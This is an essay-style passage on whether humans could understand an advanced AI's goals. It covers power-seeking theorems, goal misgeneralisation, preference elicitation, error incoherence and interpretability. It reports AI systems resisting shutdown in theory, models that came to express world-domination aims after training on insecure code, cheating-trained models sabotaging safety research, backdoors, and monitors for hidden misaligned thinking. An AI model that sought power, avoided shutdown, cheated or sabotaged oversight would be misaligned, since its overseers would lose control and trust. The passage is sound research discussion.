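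Explaining the behaviour as a habit is even simpler. Any account that fits the agent must contain enough information to generate its behaviour, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Saying "it just does this" adds almost nothing to the length of that program. Nor does describing the agent as a rational maximiser with the same kind of reward function as the twitching robot, which gives 1 to whatever the policy recommends and 0 to everything else.

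A sensible account of a person is probably much longer. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would have to specify how strong this bias is for each kind of goods, along with hundreds of other biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that every sensible account is longer than the silly ones. They also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could always design a language in which the right answer is very short.

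Such mistakes could harm whoever the machine is supposed to serve. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about a machine that might be wrong about the reward function in any way. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function by which its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss.

Yet people often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. Davidson and Lewis gave the principle of charity a similar role. The agreement has limits. In one study, Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently, and in another, people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing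 an argument.

Some of this difficulty disappears for a superintelligence. A system that is intelligent in Bostrom's sense is good at achieving its goals, so it cannot be a perfect minimiser of its own reward. The distinction also hardly matters for prediction, because the maximiser of *R* and the minimiser of −*R* act the same way in every situation. It matters only to someone who wants to help the machine or bargain with it.

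A more serious problem is that real observers never know the whole policy. They see some of what a system does and have to guess the rest, and they need a reward function that will still fit in situations nobody has seen. The usual methods search among functions of states that a researcher has described beforehand. If the description includes position, speed and fuel, these methods can reveal that an agent prefers to save fuel, but not that it prefers something the description leaves out. If the description includes everything, even the state of each atom, they might produce a function that predicts the agent very well but is too complicated for anyone to understand.

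### Two doors

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis doesn't require knowing an agent's final goal, and a simple example shows how people could predict an agent's choice without knowing that goal.

An agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to one outcome, and the second leads to three, from which the agent can pick any one. We don't know what the outcomes are or what the agent wants, so we draw a value for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes the probability of a tie zero. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the best, so a rational agent chooses the second door with probability 3/4. If there were *n* outcomes behind the second door, the probability would be *n*/(*n* + 1).

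This calculation doesn't require us to understand the agent's goal, but it does require us to know how the agent divides up outcomes. We counted the outcomes using our own categories. Suppose the three outcomes behind the second door are rooms that differ only in their wallpaper, and the agent's categories don't include wallpaper. For the agent there is then one outcome behind each door, and the probability that it chooses the second door falls to 1/2. The agent might also make distinctions that we don't. If it sees the single outcome behind the first door as a hundred different outcomes to choose from, the probability that it chooses the second door is only 3/103, or about 3 per cent.

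Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove results of this kind for agents that move step by step through a finite set of states and collect a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent starting there could do on average over many possible reward functions:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s*, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the values in the two-door example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power behind the first door is 1/2, the average of one random value. The power behind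 the second door is 3/4, the average of the highest of three such values.

Their main theorems apply to any reward function and don't require independent values. They compare how many ways of reassigning the function's rewards to the states favour each action. With four outcomes and four different values, there are 24 ways, and 18 of them put the highest value behind the second door. More generally, suppose the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, meaning a set that matches them once we relabel some states. Then, under certain conditions on how the states connect, at least as many reassignments favour the first action as favour the second.

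Shutdown is the case that matters most for Bostrom's argument. Turner and colleagues treat it as a single state that the agent can never leave. In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will therefore avoid the ghost, even though most of those functions are very different from the game's real scoring.

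However, an action that gives more power isn't always more likely. Turner and colleagues describe a junction where one path leads to three possible final outcomes and the other leads to two of those three. The first path gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent with randomly chosen values takes the second path with probability 2/3, because the second path is shorter whenever the agent's favourite outcome is one of the two that both paths reach.

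The theorems cover agents that behave optimally in a finite world they can observe completely. Turner and colleagues caution that the theorems don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of the result to agents that are nearly optimal. That makes the theory more realistic, but people must still decide how to divide the world into states.

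### Counting sheep

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad bases an objection on this dependence. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, where an agent only counts sheep. An agent that enters Dreamland can move freely between its states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The same theorem then implies that agents will tend to go to Dreamland, and that engineers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

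Nobody believes this, because a sensible agent would see that one number of sheep is much like another and treat the whole of Dreamland as a single state. But then we can't conclude much from the theorists' drawing shutdown as a single state either. They could have drawn it as a thousand states, one for each position in which the robot might come to rest. The argument depends on how many differences the agent cares about, and a diagram of the environment doesn't show that.

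Thorstad also questions the step from "most reward functions" to "most agents we might build". He gives the example of someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the road. That person could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffled the person's values among these four outcomes, three-quarters of the results would favour a crime, and adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion. But a longer list wouldn't make the person more dangerous, because people don't acquire their values from their upbringing by random shuffling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorem is therefore most informative about a system whose goal its makers have not influenced at all. The makers of a trained network do influence its goal, even if training gives it one they didn't want.

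In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's goals are random, and asks what follows. Gallow's imaginary superintelligence, Sia, might want to dance the Macarena, put the Nike logo on the moon, or achieve something "too cognitively alien to be described in English". Gallow represents Sia's desires by assigning a number to each way the world could turn out. The numbers are independent of one another, and no world is favoured in advance.

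If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. In the two-door example, the agent is more likely to prefer the second door only because it can choose again after going through. If a die picked the outcome behind that door instead, the agent would compare one random value with the average of three, and if the values are spread symmetrically, the probability that it prefers the second door would be 1/2.

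When there are three or more acts to choose from, Gallow finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. An act with four equally likely results is worth the average of four random values, and an average is rarely very high or very low. An act with one certain result is therefore more often the best available, though also more often the worst. The bias can be small. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

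Gallow also finds that Sia tends to choose acts that give her more choices later and acts that preserve her desires. The analysis doesn't similarly support the other goals on Bostrom's list, which are survival, self-improvement, technology and resources. If Sia is a very disruptive agent, her survival may leave more to chance than her death would. And if her only desire is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe.

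How much an act leaves to chance also depends on how finely we describe the results. Pressing a button that always makes one paperclip leaves nothing to chance if we record only the number of paperclips, but a great deal if we record where every atom of the steel ends up. Gallow argues for fairly fine descriptions, because an agent may care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For example, Sia might prefer to keep calculating pi rather than pause to eliminate humanity.

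*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the bias towards preserving desires, on which Gallow and Bostrom agree. It argues that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to it, because the agent has done nothing irrational before the change and no longer has the goal afterwards. That may be correct about what rationality requires, but Häggström's paperclip maximiser would still usually keep its goal, because it judges every option by how many paperclips would result.

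### What holds for any goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney looks for results that assume less about the agent and its surroundings. On Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. An agent with randomly chosen values is then more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one.

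However strangely an agent divides the world into outcomes, it can't do worse by its own standards if it keeps all its old options and gains new ones, as long as it gives up nothing to get them. Unlike the two-door example, this argument doesn't require anyone to count outcomes. Tarsney applies it to survival. A living agent can choose to do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do, and it usually has other options too. The same reasoning covers free information, which an agent can always ignore. This version of Bostrom's thesis therefore holds even for goals humans could never state.

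It has two weaknesses. First, the agent might not be indifferent between letting someone switch it off and staying on but doing nothing, for instance if it cares about obeying instructions. Second, real choices rarely add options without removing others. A machine that seizes a power station, for example, loses the chance to be trusted.

When each of two positions offers something the other lacks, we may need to know quite a lot about an agent's goal to predict which it would choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict such choices for every kind of randomly chosen goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the rest at 1/6 each. The table gives the best expected utility that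 two kinds of agent can get in each position.

| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that likes most outcomes wants protection from the one it dislikes, while an agent that likes hardly any wants a better chance of the one it likes. Neither position is simply more powerful. To predict which one an agent will choose, we need to know whether it likes most outcomes or hardly any, but not which ones it likes.

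This problem disappears for absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility could do better, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about a superintelligence with a good chance of controlling everything than about one with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and the most power it could gain is lower. This fits Bostrom's scenario, in which the first superintelligence rises quickly and has no equals.

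An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, and humans would probably not give way to a machine that wanted their farmland.

A machine that would benefit from power might still refuse to do some things to get it. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He thinks no one has proved the version of instrumental convergence in which agents would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. To find out what a machine would give up for power, we would have to know what else it valued,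 which would require understanding at least part of its final goal.

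## Experiments on whether trained networks have goals we can name

Nobody has a superintelligence to test, so experiments on existing networks are the closest available evidence. Researchers can put a trained network in the same situation hundreds of times, change one detail and run it again, or switch off some of its parts and watch what happens, which nobody can do with a person. Even when a network only plays a simple video game, it can be hard to say what its goal is.

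### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, gets past pits and monsters, and collects a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play the game and rewarded the network only for collecting the coin, which was at the far right of every training level. When they then moved the coin to random places, the network still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

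During training, getting the coin and reaching the end required the same moves, so either goal would have earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels, the network missed it much less often. But they could do this only because they already knew which two goals they wanted to separate.

The experiment shows only that the network's goal was not the coin. The network might have been trying to reach the end of the level, the wall there, or the place where coins used to be. It might also have been moving right whenever nothing was in the way, with no destination. Networks with these different aims would behave the same in an ordinary level, but they would behave differently in a level that ran from right to left or had an extra wall halfway along.

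"Reach the end" is still a useful description because it lets us predict what the network will do in thousands of levels it has never played, which is most of what we want from an intelligible goal. In stranger levels, this description might fail, and so might every other short description. Training didn't specify what the network should do in those levels, so there may be no fact about which goal it had all along.

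Rohin Shah and colleagues described a similar case in a language model the same year, in another paper called *Goal Misgeneralization*. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model, worked examples of sums with two unknown numbers, in which it had to ask the user for the numbers before adding them. When they then gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it sometimes asked what 6 was. We could say that Gopher had acquired the goal of asking a question before answering, or that it was copying the pattern of the examples, and either description predicts the unnecessary question.

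Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse often went to the corner anyway. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked inside a network of this kind and found that it had several goals, and that which one it pursued depended on the situation. They also found eleven channels, each a grid of numbers, that tracked the position of the cheese. By changing those numbers, they could partly steer the mouse towards squares that had no cheese.

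This is better evidence of a goal than behaviour alone, because something inside the network stood for the cheese and helped to determine where the mouse went. But Mini and colleagues knew to look for cheese because people had put it in the maze. The search would have been much harder if the network had been tracking some feature of mazes that nobody had noticed.

### Asking a model what it prefers

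Researchers can ask a language model which outcomes it prefers. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this on a large scale for *Utility Engineering* (2025). They showed models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes and asked which outcome they would prefer. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers.

Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, their utility function allows for some randomness. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

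P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and 0 into one half. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 1/2, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The formula can't fit circular preferences, because it requires the model to choose the outcome with the higher average utility more than half the time.

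More capable models fitted the formula better. In the largest ones, the probability that preferences among three outcomes formed a circle fell below 1 per cent. Larger models also tended to value a gamble at roughly the average value of its possible results, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. On more open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that some of these values are alarming. In the utilities they fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, lives in the United States ranked below lives in China, which ranked below lives in Pakistan.

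Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell challenged this kind of evidence in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They studied whether surveys can measure which culture's values a model shares, and found that the answers changed with details that should not matter, such as how a question presented its options. A model's answers on some issues also poorly predicted its answers on others. They also re-examined the result about lives in different countries, which Mazeika and colleagues had obtained by making the models choose one outcome or the other. When Khan and colleagues allowed a neutral answer, GPT-4o mostly gave it.

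Both sets of results can be correct. A person who always takes the blue cup when made to choose may not care about the colour of cups, and the formula gives the same result for a weak but reliable preference as for a strong desire. Averaging over the two orders can also hide how a model chooses. A model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent between all 500 outcomes, even though it was following a very simple rule.

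A model whose answers change with the wording of a question may still have preferences, since people's survey answers also depend on wording. But we can check people's answers against how they spend their time and money. Most of Mazeika and colleagues' evidence is answers to questions, and a model may be answering as a character it has learned to play.

Their method also could not have found a goal that humans can't understand. The outcomes were English sentences, so any utility function that fitted the choices would be about things people can describe. If a model had a goal that depended on something English has no word for, its choices between sentences might only look slightly noisier.

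### Consistent and random mistakes

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studied how consistent models' errors are. A model that fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal should fail in much the same way every time, so if it fails differently on each attempt, no single wrong goal explains its failures. The title comes from an earlier idea of co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently and are harder to describe by a single goal.

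Hägele and colleagues usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of tasks divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always behaves the same way, so that any error is consistent, and 1 if every error is inconsistent.

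For programming tasks, they score each attempt as a row of 1s and 0s, with a 1 for each test the code passes. The target is all 1s. Suppose a task has four tests. Model A always fails the fourth, while model B fails one test per attempt, chosen at random.

| | Model A: always fails the fourth test | Model B: fails one test at random |
|---|---|---|
| Average row | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3/4, 3/4, 3/4, 3/4 |
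| Bias² | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Variance | 0 | 3/16 |
| Error | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 3/4 |

Model B's average is 1/4 short of the target on every test, so its squared bias is (1/4)², or 1/16. The remaining 3/16 of its error is variance. Both models fail a quarter of the tests, but only model A's failures look systematic. A CoinRun network that always ran past the coin would resemble model A.

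The study covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repaired software, and responded to questions about AI safety. For the multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula that works with probabilities, and checked that other versions gave similar results.

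Mistakes were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer, partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also split attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent. They found the same pattern in the software tasks when they counted actions instead of measuring the length of the reasoning.

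Setting a model to reason for longer, by contrast, slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, probably because the models had more chances to correct themselves. Averaging many answers also helped. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. But an agent acting in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo an action and try again.

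Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones performed better. On easy questions, the larger models' remaining mistakes were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, their mistakes were more random than those of smaller models or about the same, though this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also built a small artificial test whose goal they knew exactly. They trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random. They suggest that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

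They conclude from this that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably "not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal" and will be more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If this is also true of a superintelligence, Bostrom's argument becomes weaker, because a plan to gather power over several years would require great consistency.

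But the study is better evidence about how models fail than about whether they have goals. A student who guesses on the hardest exam questions may give different wrong answers on different days and still want to pass. In the artificial test, the larger networks came close to having the right goal but pursued it clumsily, which is evidence for a goal we can name, with some noise added.

A reliable model can also be highly incoherent. If a model passes a single programming test with probability *p*, its error on that test is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is *p*, so a model that passes 99 times in 100 has an incoherence of 0.99. This doesn't explain why longer attempts at the same question were more incoherent, since longer and shorter attempts did about equally well. But it does mean that a system can become more incoherent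 without becoming less able to carry out a plan.

The measure also works only when the right answer is known, because it depends on how far the model's average answer is from the right one. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues could therefore measure only how much the answers varied. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample. That is some evidence against a fixed attitude to being switched off, at least in a model from 2025.

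In most of the tasks, the target was also what the models' training had rewarded. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the consistent part of the error would dominate as models improve, because the other parts would shrink towards zero. Bostrom fears something close to this, but they did not design their experiments to test it.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

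People might also fail to name a network's goal because they lack a concept that the network has. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn such concepts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games.

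Inside AlphaZero, a chess position becomes a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the space of such lists. To find useful directions, they compared positions from AlphaZero's preferred line of play with positions from lines it had considered and rejected. They kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's games expressed better than human games did and that they could teach to another network by showing it examples.

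In the last stage, four grandmasters each tried to find the best move in a set of positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions and tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

The grandmasters learned from the positions rather than from a verbal explanation. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes the approach of Been Kim, one of the researchers, as teaching people things just within their reach. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas behind the moves, but it is hard to judge how fully. They got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves but could not necessarily state what they had learned. A goal is intelligible only if people can both predict the behavior it produces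 and state what it is.

The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The new positions might also have been easier for these players. Still, the result is encouraging because it suggests that people can learn at least some concepts that a machine developed on its own.

However, learning one of AlphaZero's concepts is easier than understanding an unfamiliar final goal would be. A chess concept is a means to winning, and the grandmasters already knew that AlphaZero was trying to win, so they could ask how a strange move might help it do that. They could also check their answers against AlphaZero's own move. If an AI's final goal were unknown, people couldn't explain its strange choices by pointing to a further purpose, and they could check their understanding only by making predictions and waiting to see if they came true.

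Schut and colleagues also discarded concepts they couldn't teach to another network, so we can't infer from their results what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects that computers will soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand, which he calls the "dystopia of future science". But he thinks other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces, as Newsroom America reports.

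### A log of what a system wants

Chalmers proposed thought logging, which aims to let engineers read a system's goals directly instead of inferring them from its moves or mistakes. A complete log would record what the system believed, wanted, intended and merely supposed. Chalmers describes this as a long-term project on which partial progress should be possible.

He explains why knowing which concepts are active in a network isn't enough to identify its goals. If engineers find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition wouldn't be enough either. A system might represent that an earthquake has happened because it believes this, because it is working out what would follow if it were true, or because it wants it to be true, and only in the last case is the earthquake a goal.

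Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from ones that are not. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the active attitudes would be in the activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and the inactive ones would be in the weights, the numbers set by training. A log of activations could therefore omit a goal that the system has not yet had occasion to use. This matters for Bostrom's argument because a goal that becomes important only when the system is powerful might leave little trace before then.

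Present tools mostly find concepts. In 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A language model processes text in many successive layers, and the J-lens reads out concepts that the model represents partway through. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might represent "Texas" on the way to its answer without writing the word. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present it as preliminary work.

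The output is much less informative than a log of the model's thoughts would be. If the word "Texas" appears, we can usually guess how the model is using it because we know the question it was asked. But if "earthquake" appeared while a model was planning a long project of its own, we would want to know whether it expected an earthquake or intended to cause one, and the word alone would not show which.

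### What single neurons do

Reading concepts in a trained network has become easier than many researchers expected. A neuron is a unit in the network that computes one number. Researchers had found neurons that seemed to represent unrelated concepts, such as one in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network to separate the concepts in the first.

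Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, worked on some of the original evidence and now thinks that he and others misread it. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026), he came to think that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related functions, and only 2 to 4 per cent are still not understood. In 2023, researchers on a project he started at OpenAI had counted about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable, even by their most generous measure.

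Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things developed by gradually extending what they first detected. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then detected "diy", and later began to respond to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and says that the 90 per cent figure depends on choices such as how weak a response to count.

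In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested part of the idea on another model. They used AI agents to experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Given only the description, a second model was 95 per cent accurate at telling random text from passages that made the neuron fire. When they switched a neuron off and simulated it from its description, they repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. They acknowledge that some neurons do mix concepts.

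Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar result by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fired for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it was adding the name "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

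Other researchers are less impressed. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Researchers could understand individual neurons in a network and still not understand most of how it works.

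*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured in 23 open models how many neurons a model must keep for each token (a word or part of a word) to predict text almost as well as it does with all of them. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 14,000 neurons per token, and the largest needed about 286,000. If a goal depended on that many parts, people could be unable to follow how the parts combined, even if each part had a short, accurate label.

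Researchers may also find meaning where there isn't any. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A type of analysis common at the time found activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several methods for interpreting AI can also produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose parameters are still random. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives. An untrained network has no goals to discover, so a method that "found" one there couldn't be trusted to find goals in trained networks.

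### From concepts to goals

Even an accurate label may hide an unfamiliar concept. Suppose a neuron responds to a category that includes nearly all boats and some things that no human would group with them. The label "boats" would easily separate the passages that make this neuron fire from random text, and would fail only in the unusual cases. The difference wouldn't matter for most purposes, but it could matter a great deal if a powerful system had a goal that depended on the category, because the system might look for those cases.

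The best evidence that neurons can help reveal something like a goal comes from models that researchers have given hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models with hidden behaviours such as backdoors, which make a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. They compared each neuron before and after the training that added the behaviour, and the differences helped an auditor find it. They also found that this training reuses functions that neurons acquired when the model was learning to predict text. This gives some support to the argument that later training builds a model's goals from human concepts it already has.

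But a backdoor can be just a learned response to a trigger, with no outcome that the model is trying to bring about. The researchers also knew that each model had been tampered with, and they had the original for comparison. If a goal emerged gradually during a model's main training, there might be no earlier version that lacked the goal but was otherwise similar.

Mini and colleagues changed the part of a maze-solving network that represented the cheese, and the mouse headed somewhere else. A similar experiment could give stronger evidence about a language model's goals. If researchers suspected that a model was seeking people's approval, they could change its representation of what people approve of and see whether its plans changed to match. They would have much better reason to say they had found a goal, rather than just a concept, if the model made different plans and worked around new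 obstacles to carry them out than if it only mentioned approval more often. Shone and Dunlap can already steer models through single neurons about as well as with methods that need training, but changing a model's behaviour does not necessarily change what it is trying to achieve.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including ways to detect misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor for such thinking needs to catch only a few important thoughts, such as an intention to cover up a forbidden action,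 which is far more practical than recording every thought. But people have to decide in advance what the monitor should look for, and they can choose only intentions they have thought of.

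## What deployed AI systems show, and how far it extends

People who use a language model every day tend to predict its behaviour much as they would a colleague's. They expect Claude or ChatGPT to try to help, to refuse to explain how to make a bomb, and to apologise for mistakes. They are right often enough to rely on these systems at work, which would be surprising if no advanced AI could have goals that humans understand.

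In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah offer an explanation. They start from three common pictures of an AI assistant: a rigid program that matches patterns, an alien creature with inscrutable goals, and something like a digital human. They defend a version of the third, in which the human-like thing is a character the network plays, not the network itself.

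### A character learned from text

Companies train a language model in two phases, and the theory covers both. In pre-training, the network learns to predict how documents continue, including novels, news articles, computer code and forum arguments. Much of this text is about people, so the network predicts better if it can work out what they believe and want. For example, the pre-trained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write such a story, a network has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters that a network learns to simulate, which include real people, fictional characters and robots.

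A pre-trained network can already work as a crude chatbot. Developers give it a document formatted as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", and it predicts what the Assistant will write next. If the document opens with several conversations in which the Assistant is helpful, the most likely continuation is another helpful answer.

In post-training, developers adjust the network so that the Assistant gives more of the answers they like. According to the persona selection model, this refines an existing kind of character rather than creating a new kind of agent. Post-training settles which of many possible characters the Assistant is, including what it believes and is trying to do. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose goals and beliefs we can discuss even though he isn't real.

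Unlike Hamlet, the Assistant can do harm in the real world. If it decides to delete a file, the network writes the command and other software carries it out. For Bostrom's purposes, a character's goals can therefore be as dangerous as anyone else's. But if the theory is right, they should also be understandable and fairly human-like, because the network builds them from human text. Anthropic similarly expects a model that learned from human text to reason in human concepts. This is partly why *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom".

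### Insecure code and the names of birds

Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from narrow training that had unexpectedly wide effects. Researchers trained models to write code with security holes in response to simple programming requests, and the models then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. A model trained on archaic bird names wrote that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

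Marks and colleagues suggest that these results occur because training on a set of examples makes the Assistant more like the person who would have written them. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program may well be malicious, and someone who uses nineteenth-century names for birds probably lives in the nineteenth century. The results would be hard to explain if a network learned only the task it was trained on.

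One variation on the experiment supports this reading. When researchers kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it, the model did not become broadly malicious. Anthropic describes the same effect in Claude. Training Claude to cheat on programming tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but this didn't happen when the training examples explicitly asked it to cheat. The difference is like that between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in the school play.

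Researchers can also change a character just by describing it. In another experiment, they trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without showing it any of Pangolin's responses. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German.

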